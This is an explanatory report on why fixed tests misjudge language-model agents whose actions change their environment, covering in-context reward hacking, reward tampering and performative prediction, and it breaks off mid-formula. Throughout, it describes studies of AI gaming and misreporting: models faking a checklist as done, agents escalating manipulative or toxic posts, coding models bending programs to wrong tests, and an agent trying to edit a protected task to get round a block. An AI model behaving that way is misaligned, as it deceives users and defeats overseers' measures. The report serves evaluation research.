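# Evaluating language model agents whose actions change the environment they are scored in

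## Why a fixed test can misjudge an agent that acts on the world

A language model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools that let it act, such as by searching the web, editing a file, sending a message or changing a price, and it reads the result of each action before taking the next. The simplest way for developers to evaluate an agent before release is to prepare a set of inputs, run the agent on each one and grade the outputs. This works reasonably well for a system that answers a question and stops. But an agent's actions change its environment, and some of those changes come back later as input. After enough rounds, the agent may be working in conditions that nobody prepared a test for, because its own actions created them.

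### One turn of the loop

A ceramics shop might let an agent run its social media account. Each morning the agent checks how many people clicked on yesterday's post, then writes today's.

The environment is everything the agent acts on and reads from, which here means the followers, the platform that decides who sees a post, the shop's web page, and the competitors. The state of the environment is the condition of all of these at a given moment, including things no database records, such as how much the followers trust the shop. The agent has no direct access to the state and instead reads an observation, in this case one number a day. Its objective is the measured quantity the owner told it to raise, in this case clicks. Clicks stand in for what the owner wants, which is something like sales to people who are glad they bought. A side effect is a harm that the objective does not count. For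 example, a customer who buys a factory-made mug advertised as "handmade" has been misled, but the click that led to the sale counts as much as any other.

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". At each step the model works from its context, which is all the text it is given, including the instruction, its earlier actions and their results. The context window limits how much text fits, so agents that run for a long time summarise older material or write notes to a file and reread them later. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same while the agent runs. The agent therefore carries information from one day to the next as text, and that text can change its behaviour.

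Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, a paper on making such agents safer, write the cycle down in a form that fits the shop closely:

1. The agent reads an observation ω_t. Yesterday's post, a plain description of a new glaze, got 40 clicks.
2. It chooses an action, a_t = LLM(u, ω_t), where u is the owner's instruction. Today's post opens with "Only three left".
3. The environment moves to a new state, s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t). Some followers click, a few order, and a few notice that the shop has plenty in stock.
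4. A new observation comes out, ω_{t+1} = O(s_{t+1}). It is 65 clicks.

Step 2 is a simplification. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition, in which the next state is probabilistic and the agent chooses based on the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. So the fifth post depends on how the first four did.

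Much of the problem here comes from the function O. The irritation in step 3 is part of the new state, but the click count leaves it out, so nothing corrects the agent for it and tomorrow's post will probably claim scarcity again. When an agent raises its objective this way while side effects grow, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. It can happen without retraining or bad intent on the owner's part.

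### What a static evaluation holds fixed

A tester might evaluate the shop's agent on fixed inputs by taking 500 days from the past two years of records. For each day, the agent receives the instruction and the previous week's posts with their click counts, then writes the next post. A person, a script or another model grades the result. This test is cheap and repeatable, and it compares agents on the same inputs.

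A fixed test also holds constant most of what the agent's actions would have changed. For example, an agent that writes social media posts might be tested on 500 inputs, each drawn from a week when an employee wrote the posts. The employee's posts earned the click counts and shaped the followers' mood. The agent writes one post for each input, and that post goes only to the grader, so it never affects what the agent sees next. The scores may show that the agent writes honestly after a week of someone else's sober posts, but they don't show how it writes after twenty of its own.

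Engineers of self-driving cars call the fixed kind of test "open-loop". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores a driving policy in the situations an expert driver got into, whereas a closed-loop test scores it in the situations it gets itself into. Suppose a policy drifts ten centimetres to the left every second. On recorded footage, the next frame puts the car back in the middle of the lane, so the error never grows beyond ten centimetres. In real driving, the drift adds up until the car leaves the road. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with others and the ability to recover as things an open-loop test cannot measure.

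Some tests are only partly fixed. In the driving benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025), the car's steering affects the situations it faces next, but the surrounding traffic replays recorded movements and does not react to it. The equivalent for the shop would be an audience whose click habits come from last year's data and never change.

| What the agent meets on day 20 | Static evaluation | Audience with fixed habits | Closed-loop evaluation |
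|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier posts in its context | An employee's | Its own | Its own |
| Click counts | From the records | Calculated for its own posts | From an audience that read its posts |
| Followers' trust and tastes | Whatever the employee's posts left behind | Frozen | Whatever its own posts left behind |

The middle column is enough to catch an agent that discovers false scarcity and keeps using it. But it would overstate how well the trick keeps working, since real followers get tired of it.

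Most current tests of agents are interactive to some degree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader checks whether the database holds a reservation. The guide also warns that agents modify state as they go, so mistakes can compound. But testers normally restore a clean copy of the environment before the next attempt to keep the attempts independent. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, offers the criterion of whether the model's actions influence later states, observations or rewards beyond a single test instance. A benchmark can be fully interactive during a twenty-minute task and still hold everything fixed over longer periods, so it can miss problems that take weeks to develop.

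Here, "closed-loop evaluation" means a test over many rounds in an environment that responds to the agent and keeps the resulting changes. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) instead uses the phrase for a procedure in which developers use evaluation results to improve a deployed agent.

Responsive tests can give misleading results, and static tests don't always inflate agents' scores. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that each draft emails for 100 users. Everyone starts with a routine request, and both models return a usable draft 90% of the time. The older model's drafts are mostly generic and the newer one's mostly excellent. Users make another routine request after a generic draft, try something difficult after an excellent one, and leave after an unusable one. The older model succeeds on 30% of difficult requests and the newer one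 on 70%.

The newer model is at least as good as the older one on every kind of request, so it cannot rank lower on any fixed set of prompts. In the second round, however, the older model receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones and succeeds on 83.3% of them. The newer model receives 10 routine requests and 80 difficult ones and succeeds on 72.2%, so a live comparison by success rate picks the worse model.

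Li's notation shows where the two comparisons part. Let μ(M, π) be the average score of model M on a mix of prompts π, and let π(M) be the mix that users send once they have got used to M. A benchmark estimates

μ(M₁, π) − μ(M₀, π),

with the same π for both models, while a live trial estimates

μ(M₁, π(M₁)) − μ(M₀, π(M₀)).

These are different quantities, and collecting more data will not close the gap between them. The gap can also work in a model's favour. Li points out that a model that steers its users towards easier requests raises its score without answering any single request better. Evaluators therefore need to let the environment respond and also record what the agent was responding to. Without that record, any change in the score is hard to interpret.

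### Three loops with different speeds

"Feedback loop" covers at least three processes in the shop's case, and they differ in what changes.

The fastest feedback loop runs through the text in the model's input. When the agent reads that urgent wording worked, it writes more of it. This takes days and happens within one deployment, without any change to the model's weights.

A second loop changes the model. Suppose the developer collects the posts that drew the most clicks across thousands of shops and trains the next version on them. The new version starts with habits that the old one had to pick up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a banking example in which a model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which helps to cause the default. That default then enters the next model's data as a confirmed case. The theory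 of such models is called performative prediction. Language models have a similar loop because their training data now includes text that earlier models wrote. In the idealised account in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), each new model reproduces the distribution of its training data, including whatever earlier models added to it.

The third loop works through changes in the surrounding population. Followers who dislike the urgent tone gradually leave, those who stay come to expect it, and the shop next door sets its own agent to use the same tone. This loop is usually the slowest of the three and the hardest to undo.

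We can separate the loops with a thought experiment. If we wipe the agent's context and notes, the first loop starts again from nothing. If we also reinstall last year's weights, the second is gone too. But the followers are still those who remain after a year of such posts, and a fresh copy of the old agent will soon read click counts that reflect that change in its audience.

In practice, the loops interact. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of lending, where one decision may affect a person's creditworthiness, their credit score, the data for the next model and who applies for a loan. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how the second and third loops combine in chatbots, which influence their users while developers train later models on those users' data. A test that runs one loop and freezes the others can still be useful, but its result holds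 only for as long as the frozen parts would have stayed the same in reality.

Some changes in the environment would happen without the agent. For example, clicks on mugs rise in December no matter who writes the posts. Fybish and Susnjak call such shifts exogenous, and call those that result from a model's deployment endogenous. An evaluator can't tell from a click curve alone which kind it shows.

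### Changing the followers and changing the counter

An agent can raise its click count without helping the shop's customers, and the different ways of doing so call for different remedies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where an agent exploits a flaw in how the designers specified the reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Writing "Only three left" to attract clicks is reward gaming, because the clicks are counted correctly but the owner chose a poor measure.

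Tampering would mean interfering with how the clicks are counted. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into two kinds, and an agent with access to the shop's server could do either. It could rewrite the script that turns clicks into a daily score, or it could feed the script false clicks.

Suppose that the agent does neither, but over several months its posts lead the followers to prefer posts that are easy to write and get clicked. Everyone who clicks is a real person who wanted to click. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse this case for systems that choose what people see on news and social media sites. They trace a causal path from the recommendation to the user's interests, then to later clicks, and then to reward. The rule that converts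 clicks into reward stays intact, but the environment's response, the function T in the notation above, changes. They therefore call this "transition tampering" and count the user as part of the environment.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering more broadly. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms sway users' emotions to collect more likes. If that is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, they would count it as a case of reward process tampering that is already happening. This view has some merit, because the reward consists of users' reactions. But a narrower definition that excludes influencing users is more practical for test designers, because the two problems need different remedies. Access controls and log audits deal with an agent that edits the counter, but not with one that has changed its followers' tastes. Asking the followers whether they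 are satisfied may not help either, because the agent has had months to influence them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans show that several known remedies for tampering with a reward function fail here because they rest on a formal assumption that the hidden quantity, here the user's interests, leaves no trace in later states. A record of clicks is such a trace. One remedy that might carry over is to reward the system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. But then a user who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons keeps getting the old recommendations.

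Tampering with the scorer is thus a special case of changing the environment, in which the agent changes the measuring equipment. The terms used in the literature can mislead here. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment-level exploitation" for rewriting tests and exploiting logs, which this report calls tampering.

It is harder to test for cases where an agent changes its environment without tampering with the score, partly because changing the environment is often the agent's purpose. For example, an owner might use an agent to write posts that make more people care about ceramics. If clicks have doubled after sixty posts and the counter is accurate, the agent may have learned what its followers wanted to know, or it may have replaced them with people who click on anything. The developer has neither the posts nor the followers before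 release, so it is unclear what a test must contain to predict how the agent will behave after that many rounds.

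## How an agent optimizes from its own results without retraining

After two months, the shop's agent can read weeks of its own posts and their click counts. If it uses them to get more clicks, with its weights unchanged, it is doing in-context optimization. This is usually good. A coding agent that reads an error message and fixes the bug is also optimizing in context, and agents would be much less useful if they couldn't do this. In-context optimization goes wrong when the measured objective leaves out something people care about or measures it badly.

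### Two definitions of in-context reward hacking

Wan and colleagues take the term from a 2024 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues and give it a formal condition. As before, u is the user's instruction. The trajectory up to step t, written τ_t, is the full list of actions and observations so far. A person can rate the trajectory for helpfulness, R_h(u, τ_t), and for safety, R_s(u, τ_t). The agent has optimized if

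R_h(u, τ_t) > R_h(u, τ_1).

It has hacked its reward if safety has also fallen over the same stretch:

R_s(u, τ_t) < R_s(u, τ_1).

Applying this definition requires measuring task success and harm separately. For the shop, the measures might be clicks and the number of false statements per post.

The condition compares only two points, so a trajectory can easily satisfy it by chance. If both scores changed randomly and independently, about a quarter of trajectories would end with helpfulness up and safety down. One such trajectory is therefore weak evidence, and an evaluator needs enough of them to show a trend.

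*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing a language model's grades with people's grades for the same text on the same rubric. Reward hacking occurs when the model's grades rise while the people's grades stall or fall. This definition doesn't require a side effect, because the text can be harmless and still be worse than the model's grade suggests.

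The two definitions require different tests, and an agent can pass either one while failing the other. If an agent's posts get more clicks but become less truthful, a tester has to measure truthfulness to notice. If its posts score well only with the model that grades them, the tester needs a better grader for the quality that model was supposed to measure.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge adding the same constant to every score still ranks the outputs correctly, so selecting outputs by its scores does no damage. The warning sign of an exploit is a score that rises from one round to the next while an independent measure of quality falls. Wahi adds that this sign misses exploits that are present from the first round or that raise the score without changing quality.

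### Refining an output and changing a plan

Wan and colleagues, again following Alexander Pan's paper, distinguish two ways an agent optimizes in context. In the first, output refinement, the agent repeatedly produces the same kind of thing, as the shop's agent does with its posts. After each round, the harness, which is the program that runs the agent and assembles its context, adds the latest version and its result to the text the agent will read next. The agent starts from that version when it writes the new one, so changes that each look minor add up. "Only three left" may become "Last chance", and a few rounds later the agent is telling followers they'll regret missing out.

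In policy refinement, the agent changes its plan, usually because something got in the way:

1. The agent calls a tool to get closer to its goal.
2. The tool returns an error or a refusal.
3. The harness adds the call and the error to the context.
4. The agent looks for another way to reach the same goal, possibly one that the user would have ruled out if it had occurred to them.

Wan and colleagues give an example of an agent that had to delete every task with "Test" in its title from a to-do list. It found three. The app blocked the deletion of one because other workflows depended on it, and the deletion of another, "English Test preparation", because it was protected. The agent then tried to edit the protected task so that it could be deleted, but the app blocked the edit too. The agent deleted the third task, spent its last few steps retrying the failed deletions, and told the user that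 it had deleted only one.

The agent did what the user asked until it attempted the edit. It took that unsafe step in response to the refusal, so a test in which every deletion works would not have shown the problem.

### Essay editing with a model as judge

Jane Pan and colleagues tested output refinement with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model, the judge, gave written feedback and scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay in response, and this was repeated for five rewrites. Each copy was given either one or three past rounds, which made four settings and 92 chains of essays per model.

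The researchers then collected two sets of scores from outside the loop. They hired 23 people with a humanities background and assigned three to each essay. Nobody graded two versions of the same essay. They also ran an "offline" judge with the same model and rubric. It graded one essay at a time without the history, and its scores never reached the author.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders roughly agreed about the original essays. After that, the scores from the judge in the loop climbed and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. This is probably the study's most informative result, because the two judges have the same weights. GPT-3.5 could grade these essays about as people did, but stopped doing so when its context contained the earlier drafts and its own advice about them.

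Whether the judge and author saw the same history mattered more than how much of it they saw. When both saw the same number of past rounds, the judge's scores clearly differed from the humans', and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them saw more than in the one-round setting. Pan and colleagues suspect that identical contexts lead the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way. That seems plausible, but with only 23 essays per setting, the gap may have shrunk without disappearing.

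Both the humans and the judge gave rubric scores for grammar and punctuation that improved throughout the loop. The humans' scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after one rewrite or began to fall.

GPT-4 did better. Its judge also gave inflated scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds too. Both models are now several generations old, but the problem persists. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a production system in which an optimizer repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to get higher scores from a judge. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer produced a prompt that wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them. In what appears to be the same case, Wahi reports that the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

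The damage lasts longer in that example than in the essays, because a bad prompt affects every later input, while an inflated essay grade affects one conversation. The shop's agent could have either problem. If it only rereads last week's posts, a fresh context removes the problem, but if it has written "urgency works" in its notes file, the lesson carries over into later contexts. Wahi notes, however, that people can read such text, compare versions and roll it back. A model's weights are much harder to read.

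### Tweets and tool use

Wan and colleagues ran an experiment on each route. For output refinement, an agent wrote a tweet and repeatedly revised it to make it more engaging. The researchers scored each version for toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic scorer. For policy refinement, agents worked through tasks in ToolEmu, a simulated set of tools where a careless action can leak private data or lose money. The researchers used GPT-4 to check each run for unsafe behavior by the agent.

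They also tested LCO (LLM-based Constraint Optimization), a mitigation that requires no retraining. Before the task starts, the model writes a short list of safety constraints, such as "do not delete protected files", and LCO adds them to the instruction. At each step, the model then generates several candidate outputs or actions. LCO scores them for safety and has the model merge the best ones and rewrite the worst. GPT-4o then chooses from the enlarged pool. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the agent stops.

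| Model | Tweet runs with rising toxicity, without → with LCO | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour, without → with LCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% → 46.2% | 31.7% → 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% → 36.7% | 22.2% → 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% → 42.9% | 21.5% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% → 52.6% | 33.1% → 6.3% |

The tweet figures are easy to misread. For each run, Wan and colleagues compare every pair of rounds. They count the pairs in which the later tweet is more toxic (C) and the pairs in which it is less toxic (D), and compute Kendall's coefficient

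κ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of rounds. The toxicity growth rate is the share of runs with κ above zero. If toxicity had no trend at all, about half of the runs would still end up above zero. GPT-3.5's 54.5% is thus close to what coin flips would produce, and the 52.6% for Llama with LCO suggests no trend, which is a good result. The rate also ignores the size of the change, so a tweet that goes from polite to slightly less polite counts as much as one that becomes abusive.

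Wan and colleagues also test whether the average κ differs from zero, and this test is the better guide. Without LCO, toxicity tended to rise in all four models, including GPT-3.5 (p = 0.004) and GPT-4, for which the evidence is very strong (p ≈ 0.000002). With LCO, toxicity did not tend to rise in any model, and it tended to fall in GPT-4. The rise without LCO looks real, although the samples may be small. Llama's percentages, for example, are consistent with a sample of only about 20 runs.

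LCO's performance on tweets is harder to judge because LCO scores its candidate tweets with Perspective API, and Wan and colleagues measure the outcome with the same tool. Any method that keeps the tweets Perspective rates as least toxic will do well on Perspective, even if some of those tweets insult people in ways it misses. The essay study found the same weakness in a judge inside the loop. Having human readers or a different toxicity scorer rate the tweets would settle the question.

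The tool tasks have a milder version of the problem, since GPT-4o chooses the actions and the closely related GPT-4 judges the runs. Wan and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human answers and found that it picked the right action 92.5% of the time. That supports using GPT-4o to choose actions but doesn't validate GPT-4's count of unsafe runs.

The paper also reports two different unsafe rates for what seems to be the same configuration of GPT-3.5 with LCO. The rate is 6.99% in the main results but 2.08% in the ablation, which tests the parts of LCO separately, and every other number in the row is identical. For GPT-4, the two figures are 6.99% and 0.69%. LCO greatly reduces unsafe behaviour whichever figures are right, but Wan and colleagues' claim that its two parts work better together than alone depends on which are correct. With GPT-3.5, the constraints alone gave 7.09% and the search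 over candidates alone gave 6.25%. If the full method scored 6.99%, combining them was no better than using the search alone.

A much simpler method, a standing instruction to put safety above the task, did surprisingly well on some models. With GPT-3.5, it matched LCO's 6.99% rate of unsafe behaviour on the tool tasks and got a higher helpfulness score (8.41 against 6.24). It also beat LCO on tweets for GPT-3.5 and Qwen. With GPT-4, however, toxicity still rose in 70% of runs, and unsafe behaviour occurred in 16% of tool tasks. LCO was more consistent, but with three candidates per step it used almost five times as many tokens per task as the unaided agent.

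The unsafe rate also doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from optimization. An agent that does something reckless in its first step counts the same as one that does so after running into errors. In another experiment, which helps to separate these cases, Wan and colleagues gradually raised the maximum number of simulated tool errors per task. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10% of tasks with no errors, so some of its unsafe behaviour occurs without obstacles. With up to two errors the rate was 32%, which supports the idea that obstacles push the agent towards unsafe plans. With up to three it dropped to 8%, perhaps because the agent gave up early. GPT-4's rate fell from 10% with no errors to 4% with up to two, and Wan and colleagues observed that it tended to stop when it could not finish safely. The rates are consistent with about 50 tasks per setting, so GPT-3.5's jump from 10% to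 32% represents only about eleven tasks.

### What reflection can find

In the experiments so far, the agent unintentionally arrived at bad behaviour while trying to do better. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could find a specific form of cheating that it almost never tries on its own. In their main task, the model received a checklist of research work that it had not completed, and it could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist file to make the work appear done. After a failed attempt, the model saw its low reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better, and tried again with the attempt, reward and reflection in its context.

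OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts, but with reflection it cheated in 2% of 512 runs. More attempts can't explain the difference, because 512 runs of ten attempts each would total only about 5,000. The larger gpt-4o cheated in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, the rates for gpt-4o and the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview reached as high as 97%, although the two reasoning models had only 32 runs each. The more capable models needed fewer rounds of reflection to reach these rates.

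More capable models therefore hacked more in the checklist task, whereas in the essay study GPT-4 hacked less than GPT-3.5. An essay judge fails by grading badly, and a better model grades better. To rewrite a checklist, a model has to work out what its reward depends on and plan around it, which a better model also does better.

These rates don't measure how often an agent would cheat in normal work, because the tasks made cheating the only way to succeed and the prompt told the model that it was too late to do the missing work. In related runs, the model sometimes tried to complete the remaining items anyway, so it wasn't always being deceptive. Reflection alone never led to tampering on the most extreme task, where the model would have had to edit the code that computes its own reward.

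McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on its high-scoring attempts from a series of such tasks. In two of three repetitions, the model trained on attempts produced through reflection tampered with its reward on rare occasions. It never did so when trained on attempts from single tries. The experiment was small, but it shows that the fast loop of reflection can affect the slower loop of training. The same could happen if a developer trained on the shop posts that drew the most clicks.

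### Coding models that receive wrong test results

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025 and the strongest models in this group of experiments, on programming problems with false feedback. Each problem came with a few public tests. After each attempt, the model saw one that its program had failed, and it could revise the program up to eight times. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests per problem, so that a correct program would fail both. They used hidden tests with correct outputs to determine whether the program worked.

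| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

The figures are the share of programs that solve the problem, over 184 problems. All four models got worse over the rounds. GPT-5's score went up and down because it would change its program to fit a wrong test, then often change it back when the next test was correct. Claude mostly kept its mistakes and built on them, although it improved over the rounds when the tests were correct. A static evaluation would record only the first column, where GPT-5 leads Claude by 13 points, and not the last, where it leads by 27.

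In one of these failures, the model had to write a program that checks whether a number is prime, and a swapped test gave "prime" as the expected answer for 0. The model added a special case for 0 and wrote in a comment that it did so because of the feedback. Its program already rejected 2, which is prime, because of an earlier wrong test.

Such crude fixes were fairly rare in most models. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failures into categories, and its labels matched their own on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, the largest category was semantic drifting, which made up 40% to 70% of failures. In semantic drifting, the model treats its first reading of the problem as mistaken and writes a sensible program for a different problem. This is harder to catch in code review than a special case for 0.

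The result fits the essay study's definition of reward hacking, since the program passes more of the tests the model can see and fewer of those that matter. The name may be harsh, because programmers normally want a model to rely on its test suite, and this model had no way to get confirmation that the test was right. But the problem statement gave reason to doubt the feedback, and it's fair to expect a good coding agent to notice that 0 is not prime.

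Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat behaviour that scored well, made the small models more prone to hacking revisions. After training on coding problems with correct tests, the number of these revisions rose from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 in R1-Distill 8B. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training data, the counts fell to 85 and 119. Qwen3 then improved slightly over eight revisions despite the wrong tests, from 47.7% to 50.5%. It did slightly worse on another set of problems with correct tests, where it seems to have become a little too likely to ignore advice.

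### Learning from the score or copying the transcript

It is not clear whether the agent notices which actions scored well and does more of them, as the word "optimization" suggests. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that it does. They showed each model its earlier answers to a task, each with a numerical score, and asked it to try again. The answers improved over the rounds on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and olympiad mathematics. On the puzzles and the writing, the model produced the scores itself. Performance dropped when the scores were removed, and they conclude that the model is doing a form of reinforcement learning within its context.

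In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by keeping the past attempts in the context but reversing their scores, replacing the scores with random numbers, or leaving them out. The model improved almost as much with reversed scores as with true ones, whereas a model that learns from the scores should do worse with reversed scores than with no memory at all. Random scores and no scores worked about as well as true ones.

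In another experiment they gave six models, including GPT-5-mini, the same fixed set of past attempts under each condition. True scores beat both random and reversed scores, and beat having no memory, in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In 133 combinations the past attempts helped, but true scores did no better than false ones. In the other 213 the past attempts didn't help. This criterion somewhat understates the benefit of true scores because it counts ties against them, but 14 of 360 is still very few.

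According to Kwon and colleagues, the model mostly copies past attempts. Qwen-3.5-9B produced a program from the stored set 16% of the time with no past attempts in its context, and 34% of the time with the set in its context. Showing the set raised the model's chance of producing the worst program in it more than its chance of producing the best. Adding the true scores shifted the balance only slightly towards the better program.

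The two papers reach different conclusions about whether removing the scores matters, possibly in part because they used different models. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the puzzles, while Kwon and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B for the experiment in which attempts build up over time. But Kwon and colleagues' design is better controlled, because their fixed-memory experiment changes only the scores.

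If they are right, the shop's agent may keep writing "Only three left" because its context is full of posts containing that phrase, and the 65 clicks may have little effect. Wan and colleagues' tweet experiment also suggests this. As they describe it, the agent rereads its last tweet with a request to make it more engaging and gets no likes or replies to learn from, but toxicity still rose. An evaluator can check whether the clicks matter by shuffling the click counts before the agent reads them. If the posts still drift in the same direction, the agent is not following the clicks, and a better metric won't stop the drift.

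Feedback can still matter. Kwon and colleagues studied bare scores, which contain no guidance on what to do differently. A failed test, however, comes with the expected output, and an essay judge gives written advice. In the checklist experiment, the model's reflection added a new plan to its context that it could then follow. Agents probably respond much more to text like this than to numbers.

Copying also explains a failure that looks like the opposite of optimization. The agent with the to-do list kept retrying deletions that the app had already refused. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this habit in six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Let C be the context before a tool call, a the call that fails, and o the error message. Gumaan measures how much the record of the failure changes the probability π that the model will write the same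 call again:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o).

If the model learns from the error, G is positive. G was negative for all six models, meaning that they became more likely to repeat a call after it failed. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models wrote their most likely next call, they reproduced the failed one word for word in 19% of cases on average, against 0% before the failure. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and 0% for two others.

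To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. The failed call still produced 83% of the effect. So the main problem is that the text of the failed call stays in the context, where the model can copy it. The content of the error message makes little difference, and even a detailed message that named the right argument had no measurable effect.

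Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks on its own and tried several changes to the harness. Without any changes, 31% of the model's failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls made no clear difference to this rate, though for unknown reasons the model solved more tasks. Deleting the failed call from the context raised the repeat rate to 80%, because the model always wrote its most likely next call and so made the same mistake when given the same context again. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong lowered the rate to 16%, and blocking the exact text of failed calls lowered it to 8%. Neither of these two changes helped the model solve more tasks.

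These are tiny models by current standards. Within each model family the problem was milder in the larger model, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating from these results to models many times the size. Still, for a single model, between 8% and 80% of failures were repeats, depending on what the harness did with a failed call. An evaluator who tests an agent in one harness and releases it in another may get quite different behaviour from the same weights.

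## The theory of models that change their own data

In the experiments so far, the agent's weights mostly stayed fixed. If developers keep retraining a model on data that its earlier versions helped to produce, the model may stop changing, cycle between versions or get steadily worse. Even a model that has stopped changing may be a poor one. The theory of performative prediction gives the conditions for each outcome. Most of it concerns simple models that predict a number, which are very different from language model agents. Their simplicity allows exact answers, and a few lines of arithmetic can show how a test on old data can rank models in the wrong order.

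The problem is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey, *Performative Prediction*, that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because people act on an authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast ŷ of a candidate's share of the vote, and R(ŷ) is the share the candidate gets after voters have read it. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1. So if R has no jumps, its graph must cross or touch the line where the forecast equals the result, and a pollster who publishes the forecast at that point will be right. There may be several such forecasts, and the argument doesn't establish that any of them leads to a good result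 for the voters.

### Definitions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that started the field and shares its title with the survey, applied the idea to models that make many predictions about individuals. They use three basic symbols:

- θ is the list of numbers that training sets, so it stands for the model.
- z is one case in the data. It usually consists of features x, which the model sees, and an outcome y, which it tries to predict.
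- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, which measures how badly model θ does on case z. A common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, so each kind of case appears with a fixed frequency. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying model θ. In the earlier banking example, a model that rates more applicants as risky leads to a D(θ) with more defaults.

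A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

E stands for the average over cases z drawn from D(θ). The model appears twice in this formula because it affects both which cases occur and how well it handles them. The decoupled performative risk separates the two roles:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ′).

In DPR(θ, θ′), model θ produces the data and model θ′ is scored on that data. If we treat the shop's employee as a model, the test on 500 past days estimates DPR(employee, agent), but the owner will get DPR(agent, agent), the agent's performative risk.

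A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that its deployment produces:

θ_PS = arg min_θ′ DPR(θ_PS, θ′).

The expression "arg min" picks out the model that makes what follows as small as possible. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all candidates:

θ_PO = arg min_θ PR(θ).

Repeated risk minimization is the theory's version of regular retraining. The developer deploys model θ_t, collects the data, fits the best model to them and deploys that one next:

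θ_{t+1} = arg min_θ′ DPR(θ_t, θ′).

A stable model is therefore one that retraining leaves unchanged.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, another survey, a developer can collect data after deploying a model, refit, and see whether the result is the same model. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would need to know how every other candidate would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. The definitions also assume that the same model always leads to the same data, which isn't true when the audience remembers earlier models.

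### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. It may help to picture the coin as a follower who either clicks on a post or doesn't. Let X be +1 for posts on a popular topic and −1 for posts on an unpopular one, and let Y be 1 if the follower clicks. The platform's model predicts a click with probability

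½ + θX,

and the true probability is

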